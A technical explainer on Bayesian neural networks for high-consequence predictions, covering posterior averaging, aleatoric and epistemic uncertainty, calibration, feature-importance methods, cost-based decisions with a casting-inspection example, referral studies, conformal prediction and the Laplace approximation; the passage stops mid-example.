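# Bayesian neural networks for high-consequence predictions, and how to carry their uncertainty into explanations

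## Background: distributions over weights, and feature-importance scores

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) gives each of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Uncertainty in the weights makes the predictions uncertain too, and the spread of the predictions reflects how much uncertainty remains after training. This matters where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in medical diagnosis or the inspection of safety-critical parts, because the expected loss from each possible action depends on the predicted probabilities. People who rely on such predictions usually also want to know which inputs produced them. Feature-importance methods address this by giving each input a score.

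### What an ordinary network's probability expresses

An ordinary network, or point-estimate network, has a single value for every weight. Training adjusts these values until the outputs fit the training data, and all later predictions come from that one setting. A classifier of this kind first computes a raw score $f_k(x;w)$, called a logit, for each class $k$, given the input $x$ and the weights $w$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

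$$p(y=k \mid x,w)=\frac{e^{f_k(x;w)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x;w)}}$$

Suppose a network inspects photographs of metal castings and outputs 0.16 for "defective". If the weights are right, about 16 in 100 castings that look like this one have a defect. But the output doesn't indicate whether the weights are right for this casting. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate this problem with a classifier of handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should get an intermediate probability, and a softmax layer can learn to give it one. A photograph of a shirt should also get an uncertain answer, but for a different reason, which is that the network was not trained on clothing. A softmax layer on its own has no mechanism for this second kind of uncertainty.

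A theorem supports this worry. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves, where the differences between the logits grow linearly with the multiplier. The softmax probability of one class therefore tends to 1 for almost any starting input, under a very mild condition on the weights. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not prevent this. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded.

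Softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images better in practice than theory would suggest. Pearce and colleagues measured this separation using a score on which guessing gets 50%. Softmax confidence got between 75% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the architecture, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. Their explanation is that deep networks filter out whatever does not help with the training task, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weak or oddly mixed signals in the last layer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects blanket criticisms from the literature, including the claim that softmax output "cannot be associated with model uncertainty". These criticisms are too strong for standard image benchmarks. Softmax confidence is still a weak basis for an expensive decision, because a single number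 does not distinguish an ambiguous casting from an unfamiliar one.

### Bayes' rule for the weights

The Bayesian remedy is to keep every setting of the weights that the data leave plausible, each in proportion to its plausibility. With $D$ for the training data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid D)=\frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data are observed. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed training outcomes. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ is the product of the two, divided by a constant so that it integrates to one. Ordinary training that minimises a loss with a penalty on the weights amounts to finding the highest point of the posterior, and predicting from that point alone treats the posterior as if it were concentrated there (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse,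 2020, *Bayesian Neural Networks*).

In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) used a distribution over a network's weights to put error bars on both the weights and the outputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) showed how to sample from the posterior by simulating a dynamical system, and obtained good results with large networks on small datasets.

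Neal also pointed out that a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what anyone knows about the problem, and this difficulty remains. An engineer may know that defects are rare in thick castings, but not what this implies for any particular weight. The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, independent for each weight. Charnock and colleagues object that where data are absent the prior alone controls the network's behaviour, and that a Gaussian on the weights of a deep network does little to guarantee sensible uncertainty there. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, answer that recent BNNs with exactly this prior have reached state-of-the-art performance, and that it may have a helpful smoothing effect in networks with more weights than the data require. Both can be right, because a network can perform well on average on test data similar to the training data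 and still behave poorly far away from them, which is what worries Charnock and colleagues.

To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x,D)=\int p(y \mid x,w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

In practice one estimates the integral from $S$ posterior draws $w_1,\dots,w_S$, each of them a full set of weights and so in effect one network:

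$$p(y \mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y \mid x,w_s)$$

The average is over the predicted probabilities. Averaging the weights before predicting would give a different and generally worse answer, since two good networks can have quite dissimilar weights. MacKay argued for averaging classifiers' predictions in a second paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992). There, a simple approximation to the integral moderated the outputs of the most probable network and improved its performance.

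The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, $p(D)=\int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$, integrates over every possible setting of the weights. The weights act through layers of nonlinear functions, so the integral has no closed-form solution. Approximating it on a grid with ten values per weight would take $10^{100}$ evaluations for a network of only 100 weights, and the ResNet-18 image classifier in the comparisons that Sommer and Rügamer assemble has 11.2 million. Averaging over draws from the posterior takes little computation once they are available, but obtaining them is difficult. Some methods avoid computing $p(D)$ by comparing two settings of the weights, since it cancels in the comparison. Others replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. Both approaches yield an approximate posterior, and the error carries over into everything computed from it.

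### Two kinds of uncertainty

Charnock and colleagues give the example of ten dice that someone rolls and then takes away. Nine show a one and the last shows a six. Even a person who knew exactly how each die was weighted could not have predicted the roll, and this randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the dice are weighted is epistemic, and more rolls would reduce it. In a BNN, epistemic uncertainty corresponds to the spread of the posterior over the network's weights, which narrows as data accumulate.

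Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, mapped both kinds of uncertainty pixel by pixel for a network that labels street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty rose along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, where the image is ambiguous. In one scene the network failed to identify a footpath, and only the epistemic uncertainty was high there.

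Two formulas turn the distinction into numbers, and Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give both. The first is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

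The epistemic term measures how much the average prediction moves from one draw to the next. The aleatoric term is the noise that a typical draw attributes to the outcome. The second formula uses entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely:

$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(y \mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

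The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much we would expect to learn about which weights are right by observing the outcome. If all draws agree, it is zero.

In the casting example, suppose five posterior draws give defect probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.16, so the predictive distribution is 0.16 for a defect and 0.84 for none, and its entropy is 0.440 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropies of the five predictions are 0.098, 0.135, 0.199, 0.325 and 0.673, with a mean of 0.286. The difference, 0.154 nats, is the mutual information, about 35% of the total. The variance formula gives a similar share, with 0.049 of the total variance of 0.134, or 37%, being epistemic.

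Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the fifth network drawn. Without it, the mean would fall to 0.05 and the mutual information to 0.009. A point-estimate network that output 0.16 would have the same total entropy of 0.440 nats, but nobody could tell from its output that another network, equally compatible with the training data, would put the chance of a defect at 0.60.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the two formulas rarely give conflicting results, because the mean determines the whole distribution. They can conflict when the outcome is continuous. Suppose one draw predicts a single broad peak around 5, and another predicts two narrow peaks near 0 and 10 with the same mean and variance. The epistemic variance is then zero, although the two networks' predictions differ. Mutual information reflects the difference, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*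 (2026) points out, because it depends on the full shape of each distribution.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split is of any use, in three small problems where an algorithm had to choose which data points to label next. One version chose the points with the highest total entropy and the other those with the highest mutual information. After 150 rounds, the mutual-information version fitted held-out data better in two of the problems. In the third, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, the results were about equal. This is modest evidence from toy problems, but it goes the way the theory predicts: total entropy sends the algorithm to noisy regions where more data teach it little. (The split also has critics. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention that depends on the chosen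 model and features, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether these two entropy terms are the right measures.)

### Calibration

A probability of 0.16 is only useful if defects then turn up about 16% of the time. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability $\hat p(x)$, it requires

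$$P\big(y=1 \mid \hat p(x)=q\big)=q \quad\text{for every } q$$

A looser version of calibration considers only the most probable class. In an example from *h-calibration* (2025), when a model gives its top class a probability of 0.9, that class should be right in about 90% of cases. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses, calibration is a property of a model over a set of cases, so nobody can check it on a single prediction, and it gives little information about any particular casting. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 4% of all castings are defective, a model that outputs 0.04 for every casting is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them.

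Calibration became a prominent concern for deep learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that networks had become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. This changes the confidence of the predictions but not the predicted class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later studied newer model families with and without temperature scaling, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models.

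### Feature-importance scores

An attribution is a score $\phi_i$ for how much input feature $i$ contributed to one prediction. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the output to explain, usually the logit of one class, and $x'$ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image or the average casting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out most of the methods in a common notation.

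The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. It can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal, if the function happens to be flat at $x$. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

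These scores sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands its value back through the network one layer at a time. In the basic rule, unit $j$ shares out its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

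The remaining methods need only the ability to run the model. Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of an image, with a reference value and records the drop in the output, $\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }i})$. LIME switches random subsets of features off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the inputs closest to the original; the coefficients are the scores. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. With $d$ features in all, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present,

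$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added to the features already present, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, more than a million for 20 features, so larger problems call for sampling. The scores also depend on how absent features are filled in. Using values from other cases, regardless of the features still present, can create inputs that never occur. Restricting the values to those compatible with the present features avoids this but changes what the scores measure. The two methods give the same scores only when the features are independent.

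A small example from Sarpong and Commey, which explains the output of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, shows how much such choices matter. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature one half. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, integrated gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. The plain gradient is 1 for each feature, and so is the occlusion score with zero as the reference value, so each method's scores sum to 2 although the output is 1. LIME gives each feature one half if all altered inputs count equally, and more than one half if nearer inputs count for more. All of these scores are correct, and they differ because each method and baseline measures a different property of the function.

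All of the scores so far are local, meaning they concern one prediction. A global score describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The best-known is permutation importance, which shuffles the values of feature $i$ among the cases, leaves everything else in place, and measures how much the average prediction error rises. Unlike local scores, it requires the true outcomes. Shapley values also have a global version, SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive performance instead of a single output. Local and global scores can differ sharply. For example, a temperature reading that determines the prediction for one casting in a thousand has a large local score for that casting but almost no global importance.

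Each of these methods assumes a single fixed function $f$. A BNN gives a different $f$ for each posterior draw, so applying the same method to the same casting produces a distribution of explanations.

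## How predictive uncertainty changes a decision

A prediction is high-consequence if acting on it would do serious harm when it is wrong. The two possible errors seldom do equal harm. If a screening programme misses a disease that leads to blindness, treatment may come too late, whereas a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary appointment. The dangerous outcome also tends to be rare. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) uses a collection of 101,442 retinal photographs, of which about 3% show glaucoma, so a network that never predicted glaucoma would be right about 97% of the time.

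Labelled examples are often scarce too, and seldom cover all the conditions of use. At Sandia National Laboratories, Ries, Adams and Zollweg (2022), in *Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images*, trained networks on half of one simulated aerial scene and tested them under other atmospheric conditions and at other times of day, because labelled data for every condition would cost too much. Such shortages create epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, regard shortages of data, including data on rare events, as the main source of uncertainty in AI.

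### The expected-cost rule

Let $c(a,y)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers, is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^*(x)=\arg\min_a \sum_y c(a,y)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The best action may suit the less probable outcome. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

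For the castings, suppose that a missed defect costs 100 and an inspection costs 10 whatever it finds. If the probability of a defect is $p$, passing the part has an expected cost of $100p$ and inspecting it costs 10, so inspection is cheaper when $p$ exceeds 0.10. With 1 for "inspect" and "defective" and 0 for "pass" and "sound", the general threshold for two actions and two outcomes is

$$p^*=\frac{c(1,0)-c(0,0)}{c(1,0)-c(0,0)+c(0,1)-c(1,1)}=\frac{10-0}{10-0+100-10}=0.10$$

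The costs are easy to get wrong. Someone might enter 0 for inspecting a defective casting because inspecting it was the right decision, but the inspection still costs 10, and entering 0 would move the threshold to 0.091. Elkan found the same mistake in a published credit dataset, where the cost is 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

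The five posterior draws gave defect probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. If ordinary training had produced only the second network, its output of 0.03 would put the expected cost of passing the part at 3, and the part would pass. The averaged probability of 0.16 puts that cost at 16, so the part goes to inspection. A majority vote would have passed it, since three of the five probabilities are below the threshold. The average leads to inspection because it reflects how far the fifth network's probability is above the threshold. That network alone contributes 12 of the 16.

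The rule also assumes that the probabilities fit the population in which people will use them. Developers often show a network extra examples of the rare class during training, as Wundram and Baumgartner did with glaucoma, and this inflates the outputs. If the share of positives was $b$ in training and is $b'$ in use, and nothing else differs, a correction that Elkan derived amounts to rescaling the odds:

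$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A network trained on equal numbers of sound and defective castings might give a casting a 0.70 probability of being defective. In a factory where only 4% of castings are defective, correcting for that rate lowers the probability to 0.089, and the casting passes.

### When the average is enough

For a single decision of this kind, the spread across draws is irrelevant once the average is known. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the costs over the draws gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first:

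$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_y c(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,w)\Big]=\sum_y c(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,D)$$

A point-estimate network that output 0.16 would send the casting to inspection, as the BNN does. In a decision like this, the BNN's only benefit is that its average may be a better probability than a single network's output.

Ordinary risk aversion does not change this. A manager who weighs large losses more than proportionally can include the extra weight in $c(a,y)$. A manager who wants a 95% probability that the cost stays under some limit needs only the predictive distribution of outcomes. The spread matters when the decision involves something besides the outcome of one case.

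### Where the spread matters

One such situation is the choice of whether to pay for more information. Suppose the factory could learn which of the five networks is right before deciding. It would pass the casting under the first three, at expected costs of 2, 3 and 5. Under the other two it would pay 10. The average is 6, compared with 10 for inspecting without further information. The knowledge is therefore worth 4 per casting:

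$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_w[C(a,w)]-\mathbb{E}_w\big[\min_a C(a,w)\big]=10-6=4$$

Here $C(a,w)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ if the weights are $w$. The value is an upper limit on what more training data could be worth for this decision, because real data would narrow the posterior but not reveal $w$ exactly. If all five networks had output 0.16, the value would be zero.

Draws can also differ widely without affecting the decision. Draws of 0.12, 0.15, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98 have a mutual information of 0.31 nats, twice that of the original five, but inspection is the better choice under every one of them, so knowing which was right would not change the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes more generally that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the loss in the final decision. With squared error, for example, the measure is the variance.

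Structural engineers also have to choose which quantities to measure. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the probability of failure is 0.0027. But those four numbers are estimates, and if the average strength were 45, the probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high. Li and colleagues recommend finding out which parameters affect the failure probability most and collecting data on those.

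The spread also matters when one model's error affects many decisions at once. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) points out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, which changes the reliability of a system with many parts. If 100 castings are so similar that each of the five networks gives them all the same probability of a defect, the expected number of defects is 16 whether or not the networks agree. If 0.16 were known to be right, and the castings were independent, the standard deviation would be 3.7 and the chance of more than 40 defects would be below one in ten million. With the five networks' different probabilities, the standard deviation is 22 and that chance is about one in five, because the fifth network's high probability may be right for all the castings. This matters to a factory that more than 40 defects would bankrupt, but not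 to one that only adds up the cost of each defect.

Dependence between outcomes can change the best action even when large losses aren't a concern. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. One film suits only the first type and another suits only the second, so each has a 0.5 probability of being liked. Two other films each have a probability of 0.62. Choosing by the separate probabilities gives the second pair, but a viewer of either type has more than a 10% chance of liking neither of those films. The first pair is almost certain to include one the viewer likes. Tests that score one prediction at a time miss such differences. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark on synthetic data, showed clear differences among methods once they had to predict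 ten outcomes jointly.

Some decision makers also dislike depending on an uncertain model more than they dislike ordinary chance. Depeweg and colleagues proposed a criterion that weights expected cost, uncertainty about the model and noise separately. A simple version for the castings adds a fraction of the expected cost's standard deviation across draws to the expected cost. Draws of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.34 average 0.08, so the expected-cost rule passes the part at an expected cost of 8. The standard deviation across draws is 13, and adding a fifth of it brings the total to 10.6, which sends the part to inspection. If all five draws were 0.08, the standard deviation would be zero and the part would pass. Expected-cost theory does not determine the weight of one fifth, so someone has to choose and justify it.

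### Referral and high-confidence sets

Whether the spread helps decide which cases to refer to a person depends on how reliable that person is. If a reviewer always finds the right answer at a fixed cost, referral is the same as the inspection above, and the average prediction is enough. If the reviewer can make mistakes, the type of uncertainty matters. An experienced inspector may be no better than the network at judging an ambiguous photograph, yet recognise at once a type of casting that was missing from the training data. Referring the unfamiliar casting does more good, and only the disagreement among draws distinguishes it from the ambiguous photograph.

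Ries and colleagues put a condition on the whole posterior. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that one draw assigns to the presence of a target. A prediction belongs to the high-confidence set, and so qualifies for automatic action, if

$$P\big(\pi(x)<L\mid D\big)>1-\alpha\quad\text{or}\quad P\big(\pi(x)>U\mid D\big)>1-\alpha$$

They chose $L=0.2$, $U=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.2$. The posterior must therefore put more than 80% of its weight on a probability below 0.2, or more than 80% on one above 0.8. In the casting example, four of the five draws are below 0.2. That is exactly 80%, so the casting narrowly fails and goes to a person. (Five draws are far too few for such a rule in practice, since one more or less decides the matter.)

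To motivate the rule, Ries and colleagues note that a prediction of 0.99 could have a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.999. That could happen if the prediction were the output of a point-estimate network or the median of the draws. But they use the average of the draws as their point estimate, and it cannot exceed about 0.95 if 5% of the draws are below 0.01. The average therefore already reflects some of the disagreement that the rule is meant to catch.

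The limits $L$ and $U$ also need to fit the costs. If every draw gave a casting a probability of 0.15, it would be in the high-confidence set and pass automatically, even though its expected cost of 15 is high enough to justify inspection. Setting $L$ at the cost threshold of 0.10 prevents this. Ries and colleagues define low-confidence predictions, which they would send for review, as those whose interval runs from below 0.2 to above 0.8. A case whose draws are all close to 0.5 is in neither set, so a working system also needs a rule for it. Ries and colleagues also caution that a large high-confidence set is not a sign of quality, because an overconfident posterior can place cases there that do not belong.

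### Referral experiments

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of referral in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 American photographs to detect sight-threatening retinal damage from diabetes, and tested them on 42,670 more. For each method, they ranked the test images by the total entropy of the prediction, removed the most uncertain share as if referring those images to a specialist, and scored the predictions on the rest.

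| Method | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, half referred |
|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% |
| Ensemble of three point-estimate networks | 90.3% | 97.2% |

Monte Carlo dropout draws samples by randomly switching off units at prediction time, and mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Referring the most uncertain cases helped every method in the table, including the ordinary network. Dropout and the ensemble did better than the ordinary network, while the variational BNN did worse before and after referral. On images from India, however, referral left most methods worse at ranking the remaining patients.

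Later studies don't agree on which method is best. Wundram and Baumgartner compared five uncertainty methods on their glaucoma images, all with the same architecture. For the four methods that sample, they took ten draws each and used the variance of the outputs to choose which cases to defer. As the share of deferred images grew, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes) rose for the BNN, for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited during training, and for plain softmax confidence. It fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout, the best single-network method in the earlier benchmark. The choice of score may partly explain this, since variance measures only disagreement between draws and misses images for which every draw gives a similarly uncertain prediction. The BNN's variances were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth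 decimal place. Before any deferral, the BNN detected 39% of glaucoma cases, compared with 53% for the ordinary network and 71% for SWAG.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) kept a large pretrained retinal network fixed and trained only new last layers. On 366 validation images, 154 of them from patients who needed referral, an ordinary softmax layer missed 17 patients. A layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, missed 3. Deferring the 73 images with the highest entropy left no misses among the rest. Lowering the same model's alarm threshold to 0.20 also left no misses, but produced 67 false alarms. Mardhani considers deferral much better.

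Deferral's advantage looks smaller when we count patients. With the lower threshold, the model flags 221 people, while with deferral, a person reviews 73 and the model flags another 143, for a total of 216. The totals should be close, because with two classes the entropy depends only on the averaged probability, so deferral amounts to a second, lower threshold. Deferral still saves money if a second look at a photograph costs less than an appointment.

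On 1,878 images from a larger dataset in the same study, a variational last layer missed 129 patients who needed referral. Deferring a fifth of the images at random would have left about 103 missed. Choosing that fifth by entropy left 72, by variance across draws 75, and by mutual information 83. The last two scores measure only epistemic uncertainty, and they did slightly worse, as expected if many of the errors came from ambiguous images. Band and colleagues had chosen total uncertainty, which entropy measures, because both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can lead to mistakes.

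Deferring a small share of cases can remove many of the errors if they are concentrated in a few cases. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), which concerns brain tumours in MRI scans, deferring 5% of cases raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%, so roughly a third of the deferred cases would have been errors. But deferring cases by the entropy of an ordinary network can work as well or better. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) measured the average error rate over all levels of deferral. For predicting lung cancer, it was 0.024 with plain entropy, 0.039 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.064 with an ensemble. For colorectal cancer, the corresponding rates were 0.045, 0.222 and 0.121. The lung cancer results varied so much between runs that their order means little, but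 they don't support the idea that sampling weights always improves deferral.

### Recalibration and conformal prediction

A fair comparison for a BNN is therefore a point-estimate network corrected after training. Temperature scaling is the correction that needs the least computation. In Mardhani's smaller dataset, it reduced the softmax layer's calibration error from 0.035 to 0.019, but the number of missed patients stayed at 17 because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes. Better calibration does help with the expected-cost rule, which uses a specific threshold such as 0.10.

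*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) recalls the result that acting as if a calibrated forecast were true gives the lowest expected cost of any rule based on the forecast alone. This holds for every table of costs, but it requires exact calibration on the population in use, which temperature scaling only approximates. It also doesn't account for differences between cases that get the same forecast. Suppose a rare type of casting gets an output of 0.03 along with thousands of ordinary castings, and 3% of the whole group are defective. The forecast is calibrated, but the rare type still passes even if 16% of its members are defective. Posterior draws that disagree about that type could reveal the problem.

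Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a probability. One takes $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training and computes for each the score $s_i=1-\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the true label a low probability. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$, and

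$$P\big(y\in \mathcal{C}(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, and needs no prior. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the $n$ cases and the new one must not depend on their order. This condition fails if the new case comes from a different camera or population. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the sets to decide when to refer a case. If the set contains exactly one label, the system accepts that label, and otherwise it defers to a human expert.

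The guarantee is an average over all cases, which makes it weak for rare, serious outcomes. If 4% of castings are defective, a procedure that labels every casting "sound" has 96% coverage, so it satisfies a 95% guarantee while missing every defect. Calibrating separately on defective castings solves this, but a 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 labelled defects. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of labelled defects, and every set has to include "defective". With two classes, a set that holds both labels is never wrong, so all the errors fall among the other cases. If half the cases have both labels and go to a person, an overall error rate of 5% can mean 10% among those the system handles alone.

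Kiyani and colleagues proved that prediction sets suit a decision maker who wants the best result that can be guaranteed with probability $1-\alpha$. This decision maker should choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. For example, a casting passes if its set contains only "sound", and goes to inspection if the set also contains "defective". With a fixed set, the action would be the same whether a missed defect cost 100 or 1,000, so their method takes the costs into account when building the sets. Its guarantee also holds only on average over cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that someone who knew the true joint distribution of features and outcomes would gain nothing from the sets. Nobody knows that distribution in practice, so a guarantee that does not depend on it is attractive.

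Averaging over the exact posterior instead minimises expected loss for each input, but only under the chosen model and prior. With an approximate posterior, the predicted probabilities are not guaranteed to match observed frequencies. Manchingal and colleagues object to averaging because it collapses many possibilities into a single estimate. That is true of the predictive distribution, but the posterior draws remain available for decisions that need them. Recalibration and conformal prediction work on the outputs of any classifier, so they can also be applied to a BNN's averaged probabilities. Neither gives the chance that 100 similar castings fail together, which has to be calculated from the separate predictions of the draws.

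## Approximations built around one trained network

The separate predictions come from posterior draws, and starting from one network after ordinary training takes the least computation. The posterior is high at that network's weights. Several methods put a distribution, usually a Gaussian, around those weights, and they differ mainly in how wide they make it in each direction.

### The Laplace approximation

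The oldest of these methods dates from the 18th century, and MacKay applied it to neural networks. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, argue that it competes well with more popular methods and costs less. It begins with ordinary training, which minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)-\log p(w)$$

and stops at some $w^*$, a local maximum of the posterior. The slope there is zero, so near $w^*$ the loss has the shape of a bowl:

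$$\mathcal{L}(w)\approx\mathcal{L}(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(w)}$, and putting the bowl into that expression gives a Gaussian:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal{N}\big(w^*,\,H^{-1}\big)$$

The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply. For example, a single weight with a curvature of 4 gets a variance of 0.25. The procedure does not change $w^*$, so it works on any trained network, including a downloaded one.

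The exact second derivatives are too numerous to compute for a large network. Training also rarely stops at a true minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which would then get a negative variance. Most implementations use the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix instead, which needs only the network's first derivatives:

$$H\approx\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I$$

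$J_n$ holds the derivatives of the outputs for case $n$ with respect to every weight. $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, which for a yes-or-no outcome is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The last term comes from a Gaussian prior with variance $\gamma^2$. If two training cases have the same derivatives, one with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 25 times as much curvature as one at 0.99. When a network gives extreme probabilities for all its training cases, the data therefore add little curvature, and the approximate posterior stays nearly as wide as the prior.

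Some software computes the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(y\mid x_n,w^*)}\big[g_n g_n^\top\big],\qquad g_n=\nabla_w\log p(\hat y\mid x_n,w)\big|_{w^*}$$

which for the usual losses equals the Gauss-Newton sum. The labels $\hat y$ are random draws from the network's own predictions. Using the observed labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

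A model with two weights shows what the inverse does. Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and suppose the only training case is $x=(1,1)$, with a noise variance of 0.01. Then

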